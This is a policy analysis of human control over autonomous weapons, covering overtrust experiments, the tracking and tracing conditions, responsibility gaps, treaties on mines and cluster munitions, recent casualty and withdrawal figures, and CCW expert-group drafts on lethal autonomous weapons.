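People relied on bad advice far more in an experiment where they couldn't check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

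When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before its advice to 53.8% after it. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in their first answer (49% on average) than those who did not (66%).

The two tasks differ in several ways, but much of the gap is probably due to whether participants could check the advice. The West Point participants could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory. An air-defence crew looking at symbols on a screen is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues caution that they were not modelling real military procedures, so the 58% is not an estimate for trained crews.

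Advice can also change what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their choice, and the robot was as influential as the human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

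These results don't cover a supervisor who has watched an automatic system work correctly for weeks and must notice the one time it doesn't. Kahn and colleagues say their study design could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

### What makes human control meaningful

In an early account, Roff and Moyes list what can strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for users, timely human action, and accountability. Bode and Huelss object that the list leaves out how much of each is enough.

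Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, start from what control is for. It should prevent unlawful attacks, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They adapt a scale of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
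3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program attacks unless a person vetoes it.
5. A program attacks without further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and rule out level 5. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for Phalanx and other systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They would always treat learned decision-making as a reason for more control.

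This is more useful than a single standard for every weapon, but it has a weakness when operators have little time. Against the faster missile, a level 4 system behaves like a level 5 one because nobody can use the veto in time. An exception for guns like Phalanx would protect civilians better if it specified a narrow firing rule, a short range and uncrowded surroundings than if it only required a veto.

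*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", similar to the advance directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would study a weapon's decisions in slowed-down simulations, then record what they authorise it to do. This addresses the shortage of time well, because commanders decide in advance, but it offers less protection against events that the simulation left out. Devitt acknowledges that it is still an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

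### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that those reasons depend on. If children are in the target area and the commander wants to spare them, the weapon should behave differently than it would if they were absent.
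- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also realise that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A trained recogniser fails the tracking condition when it relies on the wrong cue, such as muddy ground instead of the tank standing on it. Users can sometimes solve this by changing the surroundings instead of the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, if a recogniser confuses lorries with tanks but recognises warships well, a navy could use it to look for warships in an area without civilian vessels.

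The tracing condition requires a commander who knows where the recogniser fails. The commander needs test results from conditions like those of the mission, but doesn't have to understand the recogniser's weights.

Whether Perimeter satisfies tracking depends on whose reasons count. Its conditions do not include who attacked, whether the attack was an accident, or whether retaliation would still achieve anything. Bunker officers who were free to refuse could consider these questions, but would probably lack the facts to answer them. If the Soviet leaders wanted retaliation regardless, the system tracked their reasons quite well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

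At first sight, Perimeter does better on tracing. The leaders who activate it can understand its three-condition rule and know that the world would hold them responsible. But they can't know how its sensors would perform in a real nuclear attack, so they would understand the rule better than its likely effects.

### Does anyone answer for what a learning weapon does?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

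1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns in use behaves in ways that depend on its experience, which its makers and operators can't fully predict or control.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what such a machine does.

Matthias concluded that society would have to give up these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

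Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrong targets, and the commander who sent it into battle didn't determine its target. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so using such weapons would be wrong. He had in mind machines with far more independence than a drone that recognises lorries.

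The natural reply to Matthias is that whoever fields an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to drunk drivers, who may be unable to control their cars but are responsible for having drunk before driving. Similarly, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. On this view, Matthias's first premise is false, because responsibility for taking a risk requires knowing about the risk, but not predicting exactly what will go wrong.

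This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is morally responsible, as long as the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable. Criminal liability may require more than that knowledge. Scherer writes that commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime only if they had information that put them on notice of that kind of violation, and he doubts that courts could easily apply this rule to a learning weapon. A commander might therefore be morally to blame for risking the use of the weapon but not be convicted for the deaths it caused.

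Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow them will use a weapon only where it behaves as intended, and anyone who uses it elsewhere is clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. Engineers may know its limits but leave decisions about its use to commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In that case, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

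Fixed-rule systems also have this problem. Before the Scud attack on Dhahran, the Army's project office knew about Patriot's clock error and the crew knew how long its battery had been running, but neither had both pieces of information.

Fixed rules largely avoid the problem in Matthias's second premise. People could have calculated the clock error in advance, so it makes sense to ask who should have. Nobody may be able to predict which lorry a frozen recogniser will misread, but testers can estimate how often it makes such mistakes in given conditions. A commander who knows that rate and uses the weapon has accepted the risk. With online learning, even the rate may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks, so Matthias's argument is strongest for these systems.

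Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to feel responsible and act before something goes wrong, as well as someone to blame afterwards. Whoever activated Perimeter would be easy to identify, but the system is designed to work when the country's leaders are dead or cut off. If they don't expect to face the consequences of a launch, fear of having to answer for it might do little to make them careful.

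## Treaties on mines and other weapons that fire by themselves

Holding someone responsible after a weapon has killed the wrong people is difficult, and it comes too late for the victims. Since 1907, states have agreed to treaties that restrict some self-firing weapons in advance. Four of these treaties cover sea mines, landmines and cluster munitions. Many of their rules concern physical features, such as how long a mine stays live or how much a bomblet weighs.

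### 1907: sea mines that switch themselves off

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it, whether the ship is a destroyer or a fishing boat. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII, came into force in January 1910. Its negotiators accepted that they could not ban these mines, so they limited how long the mines could remain dangerous. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the first article forbids:

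- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them stops controlling them
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target

The one-hour limit reduces the number of ships that can run into the mine, but it doesn't change the trigger or make the mine more selective. In a current of one metre per second, a drifting mine travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour and about 600 kilometres in a week.

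Other parts of the convention were weaker. It banned laying mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy could comply by claiming any other purpose. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, but had no deadline. The convention applied only to wars in which every country fighting had joined it.

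That last condition proved hard to meet. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and later mine warfare, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as binding.

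### 1996: fences and timers

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, is part of the CCW. It has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties.

Under the protocol, an army can use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without timers only inside a marked and fenced area. Soldiers must monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving it. Hand-laid mines anywhere else must have timers, as must all anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery.

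Each mine with a timer needs two devices. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up. If that fails, a self-deactivation feature disables the mine by using up a part it can't work without, such as a battery. The protocol sets a limit for each stage:

| Days after laying | Limit | Out of 10,000 activated mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No more than 10% have failed to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| 120 | No more than 1 in 1,000 still work as mines | 10 |

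If the first device only just meets its limit, the second must disable 990 of the 1,000 remaining mines, or 99%. The 120-day limit applies to the two devices combined, so a manufacturer can't meet it by testing each one separately and assuming that they never fail together.

Timers greatly reduce the danger, which can be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. In the worst case the protocol allows, and ignoring mines that people trigger or clear, 10,000 mines produce 300,000 mine-days in the first 30 days, 90,000 in the next 90, and 2,450 in the rest of the year. The total is 392,450, compared with 3.65 million for the same number of mines without timers. In the second year, the ten remaining live mines produce a thousandth as many mine-days as 10,000 mines without timers would.

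Ten live mines can still make a field unusable, because up to 1,000 unexploded mines may remain in the ground after 120 days and a farmer can't tell which ten work.

The protocol also sets rules for marking and detecting mines. Warning signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and a triangular sign must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres. Every anti-personnel mine must produce a metal detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. Newly made mines must carry their country of origin, their date of production and a serial or lot number.

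Several exceptions weaken these rules. An army that loses a fenced minefield to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear it, so long-lived mines can be left in an area that nobody monitors. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from the air need timers only "to the extent feasible". States could also put off the timer standards for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, and Belarus invoked this clause, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

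The protocol has no inspectors. Its parties hold annual conferences, exchange reports and promise to consult one another about problems. But the timer standards are easy to test. By the formula used earlier for weapons trials, if 29 mines all self-destructed within 30 days, that would support a failure rate below 10%. If about 3,000 mines had all stopped working after 120 days, that would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Testers would have to vary conditions such as temperature, but they wouldn't have to predict who might walk past.

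### 1997: a ban defined by the trigger

The Mine Ban Treaty goes much further and bans all anti-personnel mines, even those with reliable timers. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear land.

The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition in the 1996 protocol used the words "primarily designed", which might let a state argue that a mine had some other main purpose. Austria declared that "primarily" was there only to exclude anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that go off when someone tampers with the mine. The 1997 treaty omits the word and states that exclusion in its definition.

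Because the definition doesn't mention a particular sensor, it is harder to evade than the 1907 reference to contact mines. The ICRC points out that it also covers improvised mines, since it applies no matter who made the weapon. By the same reasoning, it would cover a mine that used a camera and a trained model to recognise a soldier and then exploded, just as it covers one with a pressure plate. Proposals to ban autonomous weapons triggered by people would extend this approach beyond mines.

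Under the definition, a mine must be designed to sit on, under or near the ground, so a drone that circles overhead looking for people is not one. The definition also doesn't cover a mine that a soldier sets off by wire after seeing the target, because a person's presence doesn't detonate it.

The Mine Ban Treaty has stronger checks than the 1996 protocol. Within 180 days of joining, each state must report how many mines of each type it holds, with lot numbers if possible, and it must update the report every year. The report also includes technical details such as dimensions, fuses and metal content, along with colour photographs. If another member doubts a report, it can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. A majority of the members voting at a meeting can then send up to nine experts with 72 hours' notice. The experts may stay for up to 14 days, but the host can restrict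 access to protect sensitive equipment and information.

### 2008: an exception for munitions with sensors

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Submunitions that fail to explode remain a danger for years, much as mines do. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans these weapons and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks, with possible extensions.

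The ban leaves out some sensor-fuzed munitions, whose submunitions each search for a target such as a vehicle and fire at it. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Count them |
| Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms | Weigh one |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Study the design or run trials |
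| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Test a sample |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Test a sample |

A shell with two six-kilogram submunitions could therefore be legal, while a bomb with 40 three-kilogram ones would be banned even if its sensors were better. The limit on the number of submunitions means one munition can make at most nine attacks.

A qualifying submunition is an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because it selects its target after release without a person's approval. The convention permits such submunitions but limits their number and the unexploded remnants they leave. It doesn't require the sensor to tell an army lorry from a bus, a distinction covered by the general law of armed conflict. The same conditions apply whether engineers wrote the recognition rule or trained a model. Unlike the 1996 protocol, the convention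 sets no maximum failure rate for the self-destruction mechanism.

### Stockpiles, casualties and continued use

The clearest result of the Mine Ban Treaty is the destruction of stockpiled mines. Ninety-four member states have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), lists two members, Greece and Ukraine, that missed their deadlines.

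Clearing land has been slower. Landmine Monitor reports that 31 members have finished since 1999, but the members missed their goal of a mine-free world by 2025. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, says that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

Casualties have been rising. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The table compares 2025 with 2024, using Landmine Monitor figures as reported by several outlets.

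| Recorded casualties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 6,270 | 6,929 |
| Myanmar | Over 2,000 | 1,891 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Afghanistan | 624 | Almost 500 |
| From improvised mines set off by their victims | 2,077 | 1,530 |

Coverage of the 2025 casualty figures, including the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), named Myanmar's civil war as a main cause. The war explains why the total is so high, but probably not why it rose, since Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* (2025) reported more casualties in Myanmar for 2024 than were reported for 2025. Casualties in Syria rose by 587, equal to 89% of the worldwide increase. Refugees returned there after the Assad government fell in late 2024, often to land already contaminated.

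Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). In 2025, improvised mines were the largest single cause, with 1,530 casualties, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026), so factory-made mines must have caused fewer. If the categories stayed the same, neither type of mine accounts for the rise in casualties in 2025, which came from other explosives, such as unexploded shells, or from unidentified devices.

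Several states outside the Mine Ban Treaty still use mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, and quotes Landmine Monitor's finding that US forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty would not have banned those mines even if the United States had joined, because it covers only mines designed to be set off by people rather than vehicles. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has similar gaps in membership and compliance. ICBL-CMC, which campaigns against both weapons, reports that Thailand has admitted using cluster munitions.

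### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, and all five had left by November 2026. They were the first members to withdraw. All of them border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the "security situation in our region". Lebanon joined in the meantime, leaving the treaty with 162 members, down from 166.

Two of the five, Poland and Finland, plan to acquire new mines. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that treaty members have destroyed. If Poland laid all of them, clearing them would take about 130 years at the 2025 worldwide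 rate.

Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia. Landmine Monitor considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has been making and using anti-personnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some dropped by drones.

These cases differ because of the treaty's withdrawal clause. A state can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The five states left while they were at peace, but Ukraine could not leave in time, so it broke the rules. The clause therefore gives a state that fears an invasion a reason to withdraw early.

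### How much credit the treaties deserve

The Mine Ban Treaty, which set a deadline for destroying stocks and required states to report their progress, accounts for much of the destruction. Some members would presumably have scrapped old mines anyway, and states that expected to need mines were less likely to join. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) notes that several states with large stocks, including permanent members of the UN Security Council, have not joined.

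The withdrawals of Poland and Finland are evidence that the treaty constrained its members. Both countries wanted mines and could not lawfully make them until they left. If membership had only reflected what states meant to do anyway, neither would have had a reason to withdraw.

Casualty figures are much weaker evidence for or against the treaty's effectiveness. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, had 3,493 casualties in 2025, half of the world total. The total also includes people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty doesn't ban, and some of the mines that kill people today were laid long ago. Nobody can observe how many more mines armies would have laid without a treaty. It is reasonable to think that the treaty prevented some casualties, because 55 million destroyed mines can't injure anyone, but the casualty trend can't show how many.

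The 1907 convention never strictly applied in any war, so it deserves less credit for what happened in wars. Its main contribution was probably the idea that an unsupervised weapon should become harmless after a set time. The 1996 protocol turned that idea into a measurable standard.

### What outsiders can check

The rules in these treaties are easiest to check when they concern an object that inspectors can see, a timer they can test, or a stock they can count before and after its destruction. A weapon whose firing mode depends on software lacks much of this:

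| What makes a rule checkable | Mines and cluster munitions | A software-defined firing mode |
|---|---|---|
| A visible object | A pressure plate, a tripwire or the number of submunitions | The weapon can look the same in every mode |
| A testable timer | A sample shows how many mines stay live | A sample shows how one version behaves, until the next update |
| Destroyed stocks | Inspectors can count wreckage and match lot numbers | Deleting the software leaves the weapon intact, and someone can reinstall a copy |

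Part of the difficulty predates software. A mine that throws fragments in one direction may be legal under the Mine Ban Treaty if a soldier fires it by wire, and illegal if someone attaches a tripwire. An inspector can find the tripwire, and converting thousands of mines takes parts and work. But a software upgrade could remove the need for human approval from all the border sentry guns described earlier at once, without leaving any visible trace.

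Inspectors could ask to read the code, but under rules like those of the Mine Ban Treaty, the host could probably refuse on the grounds that the code is sensitive information. Even if the host agreed, the inspectors would have to confirm that the weapons in the field ran the same version and would keep running it after the inspection. Anyone verifying nuclear launch software would face the same problem, with far greater secrecy.

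Replaceable software makes compliance almost equally hard to check for fixed-rule and learning-based weapons. A written firing rule is easier to understand than a trained model once inspectors have it, but someone can replace either just as quickly. Compliance with the mine treaties could be checked because the treaties' requirements depended on hardware, not because the weapons followed simple rules.

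Some hardware limits would still work on newer weapons. A drone with a 30-minute battery can't patrol a field for years, whatever its software does, and inspectors can measure a battery or count warheads. If the drone can land and wait with its sensors on, inspectors would also have to measure how long it can wait. Such limits restrict how much harm an unsupervised weapon can do, but inspectors can't use them to check whether a person approves each attack.

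## Rules for autonomous weapons and how they treat learning

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions restrict parts that inspectors can weigh, count or test. Autonomy depends mostly on software, so governments that want rules for autonomous weapons have tried to define these weapons by what they can do. In September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts from the CCW's member states agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument. The elements, which are not yet binding, cover both fixed-rule and learning-based weapons. The drafts that led to them rarely mention learning.

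Over three years, the group spent 30 meeting days on the elements. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave this figure at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN's transcripts of these talks are machine-generated and unofficial, so their wording may contain errors.

### A characterisation based on capability

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari quotes and analyzes the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life if no operator intervenes.

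This wording does not require AI. Nigeria's delegate praised it as "technologically neutral" on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also says that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, although AI may make a weapon harder to predict or explain.

A few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put his understanding of the description on record. In the United Nations transcript, he says that "is capable of" applies to the whole description, and that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not affect whether it is covered. The group had considered proposals to include these two criteria but did not adopt them. A weapon that can kill also remains covered when an army uses it only to destroy equipment.

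Read literally, the description covers a Patriot battery even in semi-automatic mode, because the same battery could fire by itself in automatic mode. The consequences would be limited, since a crew that approves every shot would easily meet most rules about human control. Sentry guns are harder to classify, because a gun that needs a software upgrade before it can fire without approval may not be "capable" of doing so now but could quickly become so.

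Sari sees a similar difficulty with "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded anything the weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because different sensors in a network may find targets on different days, so nobody can say in advance which components make up the weapon. Read literally, the new wording could make equipment part of an autonomous weapon just because it might send information to one.

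That reading could extend to software that advises people about targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that an earlier draft's characterisation would not have covered AI decision-support systems. A system like Project Maven still falls outside the adopted characterisation when a person decides whether to attack, but it might count as a component if an army connected it directly to a weapon.

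### Targets that people have chosen

The description does not cover weapons that attack a specific target or a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must determine this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The description still covers a weapon if they choose only a category of target and the weapon determines which objects belong to it.

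| What people determine | What the weapon determines | Covered on the chair's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, marked on a video feed | How to keep following it | No |
| A particular column of vehicles they have identified | Which vehicle in the column to hit | Apparently not |
| Military vehicles in a marked area | Which objects are military vehicles, and which to attack | Yes |
| Ballistic missiles, for a Patriot in automatic mode | Which tracks are ballistic missiles, and which to engage | Yes |

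This treats a drone with target lock differently from one that searches for vehicles, even if both use the same trained software.

Several delegations thought the exclusion was too broad. Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed wording that took account of the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had chosen each target in the group.

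To illustrate Ireland's point, suppose an officer identifies a column of lorries that can drive at 40 kilometres per hour in any direction. After one minute the column could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.4 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the circle covers about 1,260 square kilometres and may contain many other lorries. A munition that arrives then has to distinguish the officer's lorries from the others, which is much closer to choosing targets by itself. The chair's explanation sets no time limit.

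### Effects, limits and learning in the December 2025 draft

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, is the group's attempt to turn general principles into rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group had accepted the wording only provisionally, and some of it changed before September. Three of the rules relate most directly to the difference between written and learned behaviour.

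- **Effects:** the draft prohibits using a system if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as IHL requires in the circumstances.
- **Limits:** states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself.
- **Mission parameters:** states should ensure that a system can't significantly change these without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

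The rule on effects concerns whether someone can predict the outcome. A weapon with an opaque model can therefore satisfy it, and readable code doesn't guarantee compliance. The draft doesn't specify how accurately someone must anticipate the effects, or whether "effects" means the result of each attack or the overall pattern of results. That distinction is important because testers can often estimate a weapon's error rate without being able to say which object it will get wrong.

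Limits on time and area reduce the number of harmless objects a weapon encounters. A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm if everything else goes wrong. But an army that launches 50 drones with one warhead each can still make 50 mistaken attacks, so a cap on each drone would do little unless the whole operation also had one.

Only the rule on mission parameters mentions learning, and it is ambiguous about the most important case, where learning changes what the weapon attacks. Suppose an officer tells a drone to attack military vehicles in a valley for 20 minutes, and the recogniser keeps learning and starts to classify farm lorries as military. The drone now attacks different things, but one could argue that no mission parameter has changed, because the category, valley and time limit are the same. The rule would be much more useful if "mission parameters" included the target profile.

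The word "including" also means the rule applies to more than learning. A hand-coded instruction such as "if you find nothing in this valley, search the next one" would change the area without any training, and the rule would cover it unless a person had already approved the second valley. Just before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that a paragraph in the text then under discussion did not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

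### Patriot and a frozen recogniser under the draft

The table applies the December 2025 draft to a Patriot battery in automatic mode and to a drone that searches an area with a frozen vehicle recogniser.

| Draft rule | Patriot in automatic mode | Drone with a frozen recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate and limit effects | Easier in empty skies than in crowded ones | Possible if testers measured its errors in similar conditions |
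| Limit targets, time, area and number of attacks | Crews can choose target types and when to use the mode | Operators can set an area and a timer; a single warhead allows one attack |
| No significant change to mission parameters | Met, unless people change the settings | Met during the mission, because the weights stay fixed |
| Deactivate in time, or include self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Operators can override it or abort an interceptor | Operators can recall it while the link works; otherwise it needs a timer or self-destruct device |

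The rules don't treat Patriot or the drone differently based on how each came to respond to sensor data. The rule on learning affects neither, since Patriot doesn't learn and the drone has stopped learning.

The rule on effects is much harder to apply. Before the 2003 war, a lawyer could have argued that Patriot met it because the chance of a wrongful attack per encounter was tiny. Another could have replied that some shootdowns were foreseeable, because friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles and identification had performed poorly in exercises. Both arguments would have been consistent with the draft's wording. The second lawyer would have had the stronger case if the rule had specified a measure such as the expected number of wrongful attacks during the whole operation.

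In the earlier drone example, with 10 military vehicles among 1,000, 59% of the recogniser's detections were false. If a commander knew this figure, the overall effects would be fairly easy to anticipate, but terrible. Predictability alone doesn't make a weapon discriminating, so the commander would have to rely on the ordinary rules of distinction and precautions to see that the attack was unlawful.

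Under the draft, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. This would cover both retraining a recogniser on pictures of snow and handwriting new criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles in Patriot. The draft also calls for states to reduce unintended bias, including in data sets, which matters mainly for trained models.

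### What the September text left out

The adopted report is weaker than these drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, shows that a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the report's official adoption.

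The group's deletions relax the requirements more for weapons that use trained models than for those that use written rules. Predictability and reliability are demanding standards for any weapon in a complicated place. Explainability and traceability would have distinguished most sharply between the two kinds, because they are much harder for trained models to meet. An investigator can show which criteria matched the Tornado but may never learn why a network gave a bus a high score.

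Removing "design and development" also matters more for learning systems than for rule-based ones, because much of what a trained weapon will do depends on training data that engineers choose long before anyone uses the weapon. A rule about use can still forbid the finished weapon, but it puts less pressure on the people who choose the data.

### The ICRC's proposed bans

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others.

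Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has described unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This description could cover a weapon with fixed rules, such as a munition that searches for radars over an unfamiliar province for hours. It is more likely to cover a weapon that learns in use, because evidence about the weapon's effects goes out of date as it changes. A weapon whose recognition system stopped learning before use could fall outside the description in a narrow setting if "explain" means explaining the weapon's likely effects, but probably not if it means explaining each score the system produces.

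ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes exact wording for the ban on anti-personnel systems. It would prohibit developing or using a system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words come from the Mine Ban Treaty. As in that treaty, the ban would depend on what triggers the weapon, not on the sensor's design. It would cover both a drone that attacks anything warm and one that uses a neural network trained on pictures of soldiers.

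The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, partly because wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected. It also warns that police might adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain or modify them. One objection is that better recognition systems might someday detect surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, in which case the ban would forbid a weapon that could save lives. No public test shows that any weapon can detect surrender that reliably in combat.

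The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships, which are military however they are used. A bus is a target only while an army uses it, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. Some earlier drafts contained this limit, but the group had removed it by July 2026.

This limit would affect the vehicle-hunting drone more than any rule on learning would. The drone could attack tanks but not ordinary lorries or pickup trucks, even if its recogniser identified them perfectly. Patriot could still intercept missiles automatically and engage enemy combat aircraft, so the limit alone would not have prevented the loss of the Tornado, a friendly military aircraft.

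### China's criterion of self-evolution

China has proposed a definition in which learning plays an explicit part. Its 2018 position paper to the expert group listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. It works without human intervention or control during its entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
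5. It evolves, meaning that it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

In 2022, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it would ban, and left "acceptable" ones to regulation.

Almost no weapon would fall under the ban if it had to have all five characteristics. A pressure mine may have the first four but doesn't learn. Patriot and the frozen recogniser don't learn either, and Patriot's operators can stop it. Even a drone that learned during use would fall outside the ban if it had an off switch, and an army could add one without making the drone's choice of targets any safer.

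The criterion identifies a real danger, since online learning can change a weapon after testers have examined it, but it would work better as a separate rule. Armies would have little use for a weapon that is indiscriminate, unstoppable and constantly evolving, so a ban limited to weapons with all three traits would have little effect. A ban on learning that changes a weapon's target profile during a mission would constrain real designs.

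### The US directive

Directive 3000.09 sets the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Since the 2012 edition, discussed in Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, the directive has defined these weapons by what they do without an operator, so it covers both those that follow written rules and those that use trained models. Sari cites the January 2023 edition in a paper that also discusses the expert group's June 2026 draft, so it seems no new edition had replaced it by then, though smaller amendments in 2025 or 2026 are possible.

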